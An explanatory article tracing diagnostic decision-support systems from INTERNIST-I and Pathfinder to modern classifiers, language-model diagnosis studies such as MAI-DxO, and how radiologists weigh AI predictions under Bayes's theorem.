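INTERNIST-I, built at the University of Pittsburgh, attempted the whole of internal medicine. By 1982 it covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe the three weights it used:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a disease.
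- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how much a finding needs an explanation.

The frequencies came from published studies, and the evoking strengths mainly from Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, and other senior clinicians. The program converted the weights into points and added them up for each disease. Tenderness in the upper right of the abdomen added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice added 4 and fever added 1. A normal appetite subtracted 15 points, because most people with the disease lose their appetite. Each finding the disease could not explain subtracted between 2 and 40 points. The program accepted a diagnosis once it led its nearest competitor by 90 points, then started again on any findings that remained unexplained.

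Miller's team tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses between them.

| Result | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's doctors | Physicians discussing the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Named a disease the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

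The program did nearly as well as the hospital's doctors, but the team had chosen these 19 cases from 42 because the program's knowledge base included all their major diagnoses. It could not have made a complete diagnosis in the other 23.

The program's most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it treated low blood potassium as a result of a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. It also counted overlapping findings twice. People with high blood levels of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, usually have it in their urine too, but the program gave both findings full weight. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use with patients.

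### The "Greek Oracle"

With INTERNIST-I, the doctor entered the findings, answered the program's questions and waited for a diagnosis, as if a consultant had taken over the case. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that this model was one reason so few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs. Both had worked on the Pittsburgh project that produced INTERNIST-I, and they described how their views had changed.

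Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a consultation typically took 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary. Few doctors needed that much help, because a difficult case rarely left them with no idea how to proceed. They usually had a narrower question, such as which diseases resemble gout or what to check next.

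The team therefore turned the same knowledge base into a set of tools called Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. A doctor could enter a few findings and get a list of possible diseases within seconds or minutes. Fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced 135 possibilities, with a slow bacterial infection of the heart at the top. The doctor could also name a suspected disease and see which findings supported it, which were missing and what to look for next. QMR still combined the findings, but the doctor chose which ones to enter and interpreted the list. Miller calls the intelligent clinician the most important component of the system.

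This is a good argument about what doctors will use, but a weaker one about who should combine the evidence, because doctors can have sensible ideas about a hard case and still weigh the findings badly, as the editors and nurses in the experiments of the 1960s apparently did.

### Pathfinder, a close relative of PIP

Some groups had continued with Bayes's theorem. *A Decision-Driven System to Collect the Patient History* (Haug, Warner and colleagues, 1987) described a program in Utah that questioned lung patients directly. Five physicians helped estimate how often each symptom occurred with and without each disease, and the computer used the patient's answers to list up to five diagnoses for the doctor. It chose its questions according to which diseases looked likely, so it asked each patient about 51 questions, compared with 182 on a paper questionnaire. The lists included 74% of the patients'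 lung diseases with the computer's questions and 75% with the questionnaire, though the two methods were tested on different patients.

Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, followed Edwards's design more closely. It helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue under a microscope. Heckerman and colleagues thought pathologists made two kinds of error, misrecognizing features and combining them inaccurately, and they worked mainly on the second. An ordinary expert system tends to copy the expert's mistakes, and they wanted a program that could reason better than the expert. Hink and Woods (1987), in *How Humans Process Uncertain Knowledge*, saw the same opportunity but warned that the uncertain judgments experts supply are also suspect.

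The team came to use Bayes's theorem partly by accident. They first tried if–then rules, then an alternative theory of evidence, and their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, was satisfied with the results. They then switched the program to simple Bayesian multiplication without telling him. After a few cases, he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved significantly. A later formal study found that the Bayesian version agreed with Nathwani more often than a version using certainty factors.

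This version assumed that features were conditionally independent, which was wrong for lymph nodes. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that nearby channels in the tissue are damaged. The team's next version used a belief network, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the first. If a feature has an arrow only from the disease, the expert gives one set of probabilities for each disease. If it also has an arrow from another feature, the expert gives a set for each disease and each state of that other feature.

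The network contained 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 because software calculated the rest from those. Building it took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the version that assumed independence. In the appendicitis example, a network would allow for the overlap between guarding and rigidity.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 cases. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered the features she saw. Nathwani read only her list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. The simpler version's best diagnosis matched the one from his probabilities in 47 cases, and the network's matched in 50. Nathwani also rated the network's probabilities about one point higher on a ten-point scale, without knowing which version had produced them.

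The network did clearly better in 12 cases, and its treatment of dependence contributed in eight of them. The pathologist had reported overlapping features in only three of those eight. In the other five, the improvement came from better estimates. When Nathwani was asked for the color of a certain type of cell in a disease, he had to average over several kinds of cell in his head. He did better when he could first say which kind was likely and then give the color for each. Edwards had expected people to judge small pieces of evidence better than large ones, and here breaking the question into parts helped the expert as well as the computer.

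The test does not show that the program combined evidence better than the expert, because his judgment was the standard. The paper's claim that the network was at least as accurate as he was is also too strong, since failing to find a clear difference in 53 cases is not good evidence that there is none. The test did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in a separate study, the non-specialist's mistakes in recognizing features had completely hidden the difference between the versions. For a pathologist in an ordinary hospital, then, recognizing the features correctly probably mattered more than whether the computer allowed for their overlap.

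Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, came to favor belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### Who combines the evidence now?

Even Pathfinder, which could calculate a diagnosis, only displayed the probability of each disease and suggested which features to examine next. Heckerman and colleagues left the diagnosis to the doctor because the best choice depended on what the patient wanted. With a 90% chance of glandular fever and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, one patient might want treatment at once, while another might delay it because it could cause infertility.

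| System | Who judged the strength of evidence | Who combined it | Who concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Experts, as each report arrived | Computer | Computer, subject to a commander's veto |
| MYCIN | Specialists, in advance | Computer | Computer advised, doctor decided |
| INTERNIST-I | Senior clinicians and published studies | Computer | Computer proposed diagnoses, doctor decided |
| Utah program | Physicians, published studies and older data | Computer, for the patient's answers | Doctor |
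| QMR | Same sources as INTERNIST-I | Computer for the findings entered, doctor for the whole case | Doctor |
| Pathfinder | One expert, in advance | Computer, for the features entered | Pathologist, treating doctors and patient |

In PIP, Edwards had people supply judgments and a machine combine them. He suggested treating the commander's opinion as one more piece of evidence for the computer to weigh. In most later decision support, the doctor does the combining, weighing the computer's output along with everything else.

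One of the Utah program's lists gave pneumonia a probability of 56%. Suppose the doctor then hears a sound through the stethoscope that is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, and is independent of the patient's answers. The probability should rise to 79%. Edwards would have had the doctor enter the ratio of 3 and let the computer update the odds. Later systems usually left the doctor to make this revision without help.

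### Were the reasons good ones?

Programs often lacked important information, which is the best reason for leaving the final judgement to doctors. INTERNIST-I, for example, could not represent the order of events. Miller compares two patients with abdominal pain. One has pain that begins around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, as in appendicitis. The other has had pain in the lower right for a long time and later develops it around the navel, as can happen in Crohn's disease. The program would have received almost the same findings for both, apart from whether the pain was acute or chronic.

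Edwards's answer was to have the doctor judge how strongly the missing fact favors each disease and let the machine do the rest. This works when someone notices the fact and the program can accept it, but not when the true disease is missing from the program's list. A person must then be able to reject the whole list. Edwards wanted people to complete the list before the evidence arrived, which is often impossible in medicine.

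Time was a serious obstacle to using these programs, but that doesn't make Edwards's reasoning wrong. A doctor who has to spend an hour typing will avoid a program however well it combines evidence, and PIP, which required a separate judgment for every finding, would have been slow too. Miller (1994) acknowledged in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was yet in widespread use. However, a commercial version of Pathfinder went on sale in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

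Legal liability gives doctors a reason to want control over the final diagnosis. Heckerman and Nathwani mention that experts worry about being sued for a wrong diagnosis, and Nathwani imagined himself as the patient to keep this worry out of Pathfinder's values. But liability concerns who pays for an error, and a hospital could hold a doctor responsible for checking the inputs while a computer combined them. Liability makes diagnosis worse if doctors override a sound calculation because they feel safer defending their own opinion.

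Trust is harder to dismiss as a reason for leaving the final judgement to the doctor. MYCIN's designers wanted doctors to be able to follow its reasoning, and Miller and colleagues listed INTERNIST-I's inability to explain its reasoning among the faults to correct before clinical use. An explanation can expose a bad input, such as the misattributed potassium. Doctors also need to know what a program can do. The Pittsburgh team found that an hour's lecture was not enough to teach physicians to use QMR. The physicians expected functions it didn't have and overlooked ones it did, and Miller suspects that its sales later faltered because of poor training.

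These are good reasons for a doctor to check a program's inputs, its list of diseases and whether its advice fits the patient's wishes, but they don't show that doctors are good at combining the program's diagnosis with their own. The Leeds program seemed to help the doctors who used it, but the eight-hospital study can't show whether their final diagnoses were more or less accurate than the program's, because its accuracy figures for the two cover different sets of patients.

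## Do today's AI systems revise a diagnosis correctly?

In Edwards's design, the computer multiplied likelihood ratios, so any error in its answer came from the ratios people supplied or from findings that overlapped. Most current diagnostic AI contains no such calculation. An image classifier turns an X-ray directly into a probability, and a language model turns a description of the patient into a written diagnosis. Both have learned from examples to give answers that fit the evidence, but neither is guaranteed to combine the evidence as Bayes's theorem requires.

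### How a classifier arrives at a probability

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that starts with the brightness of each pixel and ends with a number between 0 and 1. Developers train it on images whose diagnosis they know, adjusting the multipliers so that the output moves toward 1 for patients with the disease and toward 0 for the rest. Under the usual scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the best output for an image is the share of similar-looking training images that came from patients with the disease.

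A neural network improves on the older programs when two signs on an X-ray tend to occur together, because it can learn how much weight to give the pair, and nobody has to assume that the signs are independent. But the network has no separate entry for the prior odds. When the Salt Lake City program gave normal hearts too low a prior, its developers could have fixed the error by changing a number in a table. In a neural network, the frequency of the disease in the training images influences all the multipliers.

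A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease turns out to be present. Among patients given a 30% probability, for example, about 30 in 100 should have the disease. A hospital can check a classifier's calibration by grouping past patients by the probability it gave them and counting how many in each group had the disease. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A program that gave every patient the hospital's overall rate of appendicitis would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help doctors distinguish patients who have appendicitis from those who don't.

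### When the disease is rarer in the new hospital

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train a classifier at a hospital where 20% of chest X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, and that it is well calibrated there. A second hospital, where only 5% of chest X-rays come from such patients, buys it. The classifier gives one patient there a 50% probability of pneumonia.

At the first hospital, the prior odds were 1:4. An output of 50% means posterior odds of 1:1, so the image must have had a likelihood ratio of 4. At the second hospital, the prior odds are 1:19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4:19, a probability of 17%. In general:

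corrected odds = classifier's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

| Classifier's output | Likelihood ratio of the image | Correct probability at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 4 | 17% |
| 80% | 16 | 46% |
| 95% | 76 | 80% |

Without the correction, doctors at the second hospital would expect pneumonia in half of the patients with an output of 50% but find it in about one in six. The error can be larger, because developers often add images of a rare disease to give the network enough examples. If half the training images had shown pneumonia, an output of 95% would correspond to a probability of only 50% at the second hospital.

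A common test of classifiers would not detect this problem, because it measures how often a patient with the disease gets a higher output than a patient without it. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the order of the patients stays the same and the classifier would score equally well at both hospitals.

The correction also assumes that pneumonia and healthy lungs look the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital has a different scanner, or sees patients earlier in the illness, the likelihood ratios change too, and changing the prior doesn't fix them. Both the prior and the likelihood ratios changed when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals.

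### Probabilities in prose

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in its training text. If it writes that pneumonia is 70% likely, it has predicted the "70%" in the same way as the words around it. It may write pages of reasoning first, including a correct use of Bayes's theorem, or it may give the number without any written reasoning.

In theory, such a model should still behave in a roughly Bayesian way. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, explains that predicting the next word well requires estimating what sort of text this is and revising that estimate as more text arrives. But it adds that real language models only partly pass the tests for this. One failure is that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, contrary to Bayes's theorem.

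An early medical test used the cases from the survey in which 553 US practitioners had overestimated the probability of disease. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave these cases to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They ran each prompt 100 times and took the median, because the model's answers varied from run to run. The table adds the likelihood ratio that each pair of medians implies.

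| Condition | GPT-4 before the test (evidence supports) | GPT-4 after a positive result (evidence supports) | Ratio implied by GPT-4's medians | Ratio in published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 7 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer | 1% (0.2–0.3%) | 8% (3–9%) | 9 | 13–33 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 3% (1–4%) | 69% (2–11%) | 72 | 2–2.7 |
| Urinary infection | 26% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8%) | 26 | 9 |

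GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the practitioners' both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the practitioners in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. The fifth case, not in the table, was a pure probability puzzle with an answer of 2%. GPT-4 almost always got it right, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%.

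The final estimates in the heart case are misleading. GPT-4 and the practitioners both finished at about 70%, but GPT-4 started from 3%, a better prior than the practitioners' 10%. Its revision was worse because it treated a positive stress test as more than three times as strong as the practitioners did, and they had already overrated it badly. For breast cancer, GPT-4's answer after a positive mammogram was within the correct range only because its prior was too high and its implied likelihood ratio too low. Since GPT-4 could solve the puzzle, its main weakness was probably in judging the strength of a real test, not in the arithmetic.

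The question about the urinary case was misleading because it described an infection, when the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some practitioners noticed this, but GPT-4 apparently treated the case as an infection. No method of combining evidence would have produced the right answer from that premise.

### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have since returned to tasks like Edwards's, where they can calculate the correct probability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared language models from five families that had not yet been trained as assistants, and found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

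Larger models are more consistent, but they can still revise by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the poker-chip experiment for seven open models, all from 2024 and well behind today's leading ones. In one task, a model received 100 coin flips one at a time and predicted the next. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. After six heads in eight flips, for example, it is 70%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, as Edwards's subjects did, while the larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

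The same models overshot in a medical task. They received a patient's symptoms over several messages and sorted 100 cases into emergency, urgent, observation or routine. Even when the simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classified between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies. The largest models correctly classified nearly every emergency, but they also classified cases that needed observation as routine.

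Other studies also found overreaction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question and then received advice without seeing its earlier answer. Advice that contradicted the answer changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had nearly the correct effect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models searching through biochemical data clung to their prior beliefs, and found that they overreacted to new results. If a diagnostic model behaves like this, a doctor who mentions a doubt could change its diagnosis more than the doubt justifies.

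The strongest results come from newer models that reason at length before answering. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of past cases, then asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and a decision under stated costs. This let them separate errors of belief from errors of decision, which can do the same harm. In the earlier surgical example, the surgeon should operate if the probability of appendicitis is above 25%. If the true probability is 65%, a model that estimates 20% and therefore waits has made an error of belief, while one that correctly estimates 65% and still waits has made an error of decision.

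When cases had no features or only one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors of either kind with reasoning switched on. With three or five features, they did make errors, mostly of belief. In the five-feature cases, a model had to learn from 300 past cases, which is more like reading through hospital records than solving a textbook problem. Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable disagreement about the rule. The outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt left this out, and the models' estimates looked better when Sun and colleagues scored them under a rule where it mattered which features were present.

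Reasoning also made a large difference to decisions. With it switched off, GPT-5.5 often chose actions that did not fit its own estimates. Even when the researchers supplied the correct probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would have done so every time.

### Training a model to imitate Bayes

If a language model doesn't revise correctly by itself, developers can try to teach it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with a task about choosing flights. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. It must infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A small program can do this exactly with Bayes's theorem.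 *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains the method, which is to train the language model to mimic that program's predictions.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the resulting models. They used three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from Google:

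| Training | Recommendations that match the Bayesian program |
|---|---|
| None for this task | About 33%, the level of chance |
| The flights users really preferred | 69% |
| The program's recommendations | 84% |

Imitating a fallible program works better than learning from the right answers, probably because the user's choice in the early rounds often depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. The program's recommendation is what the evidence supports at that point, even when it proves wrong, so it is a better example of how to revise.

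Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to the trained models, as Bayes's theorem requires. The Bayes-trained model still disagreed with the program about one time in six, but in those cases it usually gave most weight to the program's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity, and altering these estimates partly changed its recommendations. So the model had learned something more like a belief than a list of memorized responses.

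In medicine, this method would first need a Bayesian program to imitate, with reliable frequencies for each finding in each disease. Where such a program exists, a language model could run it instead of imitating it, and the multiplication would be exact.

### MAI-DxO, a simulated panel of doctors

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is the best-known attempt to make a language model reason through a diagnosis in steps. It is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of several doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the file doesn't mention,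 the second model invents a plausible result.

Each round goes roughly like this:

1. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, ranked by probability, and revises the probabilities after every new finding.
2. "Dr. Test-Chooser" selects up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
3. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
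4. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests that would reveal the same thing and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
5. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.
6. The panel debates, then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a final diagnosis.

A third language model compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

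Dr. Hypothesis has the job that Edwards gave to the computer. It is instructed to update "in a Bayesian manner", but no separate program multiplies the odds. The same language model judges how strong a finding is, combines it with the rest and reports the result. Telling a model to follow Bayes's theorem doesn't ensure that it will. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models weighing the arguments of a prosecution and a defense still departed from the theorem when the prompt told them to follow it.

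The panel did improve results, mostly by saving money. These are the figures with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

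The 21 physicians were generalists, worked on only the 56 most recent cases and could not look anything up.

Nori and colleagues also read cases where o3 and the panel disagreed. They thought o3 alone tended to anchor, or stick to its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning with a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right answer for $795. This impression comes from selected cases and is in tension with the experiments in which models overreacted to new evidence. A controlled test would give a model the same findings in different orders and see whether its final probabilities changed.

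In October 2026, *Science* published a larger study with newer models. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the very hard journal cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, who could now use reference materials. In the more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that the 325 emergency cases came from the records of patients admitted from a hospital's emergency department.

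The differences are large, and the emergency cases weaken the objection that the journal's puzzles are unlike ordinary practice. But the cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone on problems that a hospital would often refer to a specialist or a team.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying models. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, GPT-5 with a short prompt was right in 78.9% of the hard cases, and the panel added only about four points. The panel raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that Microsoft plans to test the system alongside normal care at a Boston hospital, with patients' consent.

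### Being right more often and revising correctly

A system can diagnose more accurately than doctors without being better at revising a diagnosis. Its advantage may instead come from having more information about rare diseases or choosing more informative tests. In the Microsoft studies, the physicians and the AI chose their own questions and tests, so they were not combining the same evidence. The published scores measure final diagnoses and costs, not whether Dr. Hypothesis's probabilities were calibrated as evidence came in.

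Before giving a machine the whole diagnosis, a hospital would mainly need to know how accurate it is and how much harm its mistakes do. The *Science* results are strong evidence in the machine's favor. The hospital would also need to know how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. Nori and colleagues could not measure this, because every patient in their cases was seriously ill. A system tested only on such patients could have the same trouble in general practice as the classifier at the second hospital.

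Edwards's argument for letting machines combine findings holds only if they revise a diagnosis correctly, or at least better than a doctor would with the same findings. The machine's output must be usable as a probability, because someone will compare it with a treatment threshold or combine it with the next finding.

Suppose two programs each name the right disease in 80 of 100 cases, but one always gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 80% and the other always gives it 99%. A new test result arrives that is independent of the earlier evidence and ten times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. An 80% probability falls to 29%, and the doctor should look for another disease. A 99% probability falls only to 91%, and the doctor would probably treat the wrong disease.

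## How do radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading?

A doctor who receives a machine's output has usually already seen some of the same evidence and formed an opinion. This happens most often in radiology. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

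*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first issued in 2023 and revised in August 2026) measures how well radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own reading. Much like the poker-chip studies, the experiment estimates the weight people give to a piece of evidence and compares it with the weight Bayes's theorem requires.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

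The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose 324 past Stanford patients from their chest X-rays and records. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. For each possible condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, the clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. It counts as contextual information, meaning information about a patient that the doctor has but the AI was not given. Such information can matter a good deal. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from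 pneumonia, and without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. Because of its age, its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. How the radiologists used its predictions is of more lasting interest.

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with AI and another without it would have required a very large number of them. Each radiologist therefore worked under both conditions, in one of three designs:

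| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients under each of the four combinations, none seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

The second and third designs compare the same radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI's help. In the second, a radiologist might remember the AI's earlier prediction, but the researchers found no sign of this after the two-week gap. The third avoids this memory problem but doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look.

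Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy, as well as 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also had to pass a short quiz, which included a question on whether the AI used the clinical history.

To score the answers, the researchers asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to judge all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. They relied on specialists rather than test results because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and hospitals mostly do further tests on patients whose radiologist already suspected something.

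### Better advice without better readings

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the central part of the chest. The AI agreed with the specialists on these findings more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Given a random patient with a finding and another without it, the AI would assign the first a higher probability 85% of the time. A formula combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own would have raised this to 88%.

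When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probabilities were about 18% closer to those predictions, but no closer to the specialists' verdicts. Without the AI or the clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the verdict (0% or 100%) was about 23 percentage points. Adding the AI widened the gap by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding the clinical history narrowed it by about 0.9 points, or 4%. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer.

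The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's help improved readings when it put the probability of a finding near zero, but made them worse when it put the probability between roughly 20% and 60%. Help also improved readings when the radiologist had been unsure, and worsened them when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

The gap is an imperfect score because it rewards people for sounding certain, as did one of the payment schemes in the chip experiments. But the recommendations for treatment and follow-up showed the same pattern, so the way people used the slider doesn't fully explain the harm.

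A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse on average with an AI prediction, since they could ignore it if it added nothing. The losses must therefore come from how the radiologists used the predictions or what they believed about them.

### A model with two weights

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the formula that expresses conservatism as a weight on the evidence:

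log posterior odds = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The odds a radiologist gave for the same patient without the AI serve as the prior odds. These have weight d, and the AI's evidence has weight b. A radiologist who combines the two correctly gives each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1) and uses the right likelihood ratio for the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own (b < d), and automation bias as giving it too much (b > d).

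The other possible error is in the likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so they often react to the same shadow. To use the AI's prediction correctly, the radiologist has to ask how much more probable that prediction is with the disease than without it, *given what the radiologist has already seen*. A radiologist who ignores this condition and treats the prediction as independent evidence commits signal dependence neglect. Counting guarding and rigidity as separate signs of appendicitis is the same mistake.

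The correct ratio is known in a chip experiment but not for an AI's prediction about an X-ray, so the researchers had to estimate it. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones, and treated the model's output as the correct posterior probability. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct for chance variation in any one person's answers.

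They then compared three versions of the formula. In one, radiologists take the AI's ratio at face value. In the other two, radiologists allow for its overlap with what they have seen, either for the condition in question or for all the conditions together. The face-value version fitted much better than the others, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which suggests that the radiologists made both errors.

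### Why one error is harmless and the other is not

Automation neglect alone reduces the benefit of good advice but does not make the advice harmful. Suppose a radiologist's own odds are 1:4, or 20%, and the AI supplies independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The correct posterior odds are 10:4, a probability of 71%. If the radiologist gives full weight to their own opinion but a weight of only 0.26 to the AI, the likelihood ratio falls to 10^0.26, about 1.8, and the probability rises to only 31%.

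That is much too low, but it is closer to 71% than the original 20% was. The decision cannot get worse either, because a radiologist who moves toward the correct probability and stops short can only cross thresholds that the correct probability also crosses. If the threshold for follow-up is 25%, the radiologist switches to recommending follow-up, which is the correct decision at 71%. If the threshold is 50%, the radiologist wrongly recommends no follow-up, but would have made the same mistake without the AI.

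This argument requires d to be exactly 1, as the paper's proof shows. With d = 0.88, a radiologist's own opinion moves toward even odds. Someone who starts at 10% and receives an uninformative prediction, with a ratio of 1, ends up at almost 13%, which could move them across a threshold for no good reason. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to apply, and their estimate from a larger pooled set of findings was 1.07.

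Signal dependence neglect can do harm even when both weights are 1, because it can lead a radiologist to update in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of it. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But the radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow and already puts the probability at 60%. An AI trained to detect such shadows would normally give a patient who has one a probability much higher than 30%, so for this radiologist the prediction is evidence against the finding, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1/2.

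The correct probability is then 43%. With the estimated weights and the face-value ratio, the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to 64%. If the patient does not have the finding, the AI prediction has made the reading worse despite containing useful information.

The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, though according to the statistical model they should have lowered them. The next table groups the readings by how the AI's evidence, taken at face value, compared with its true value to that radiologist. Negative numbers mean that the AI's help brought the radiologist closer to the specialists' verdict.

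| AI's evidence, given what the radiologist had seen | Share of readings | Observed change in gap | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as at face value, and at least as strong | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Same direction, but weaker | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

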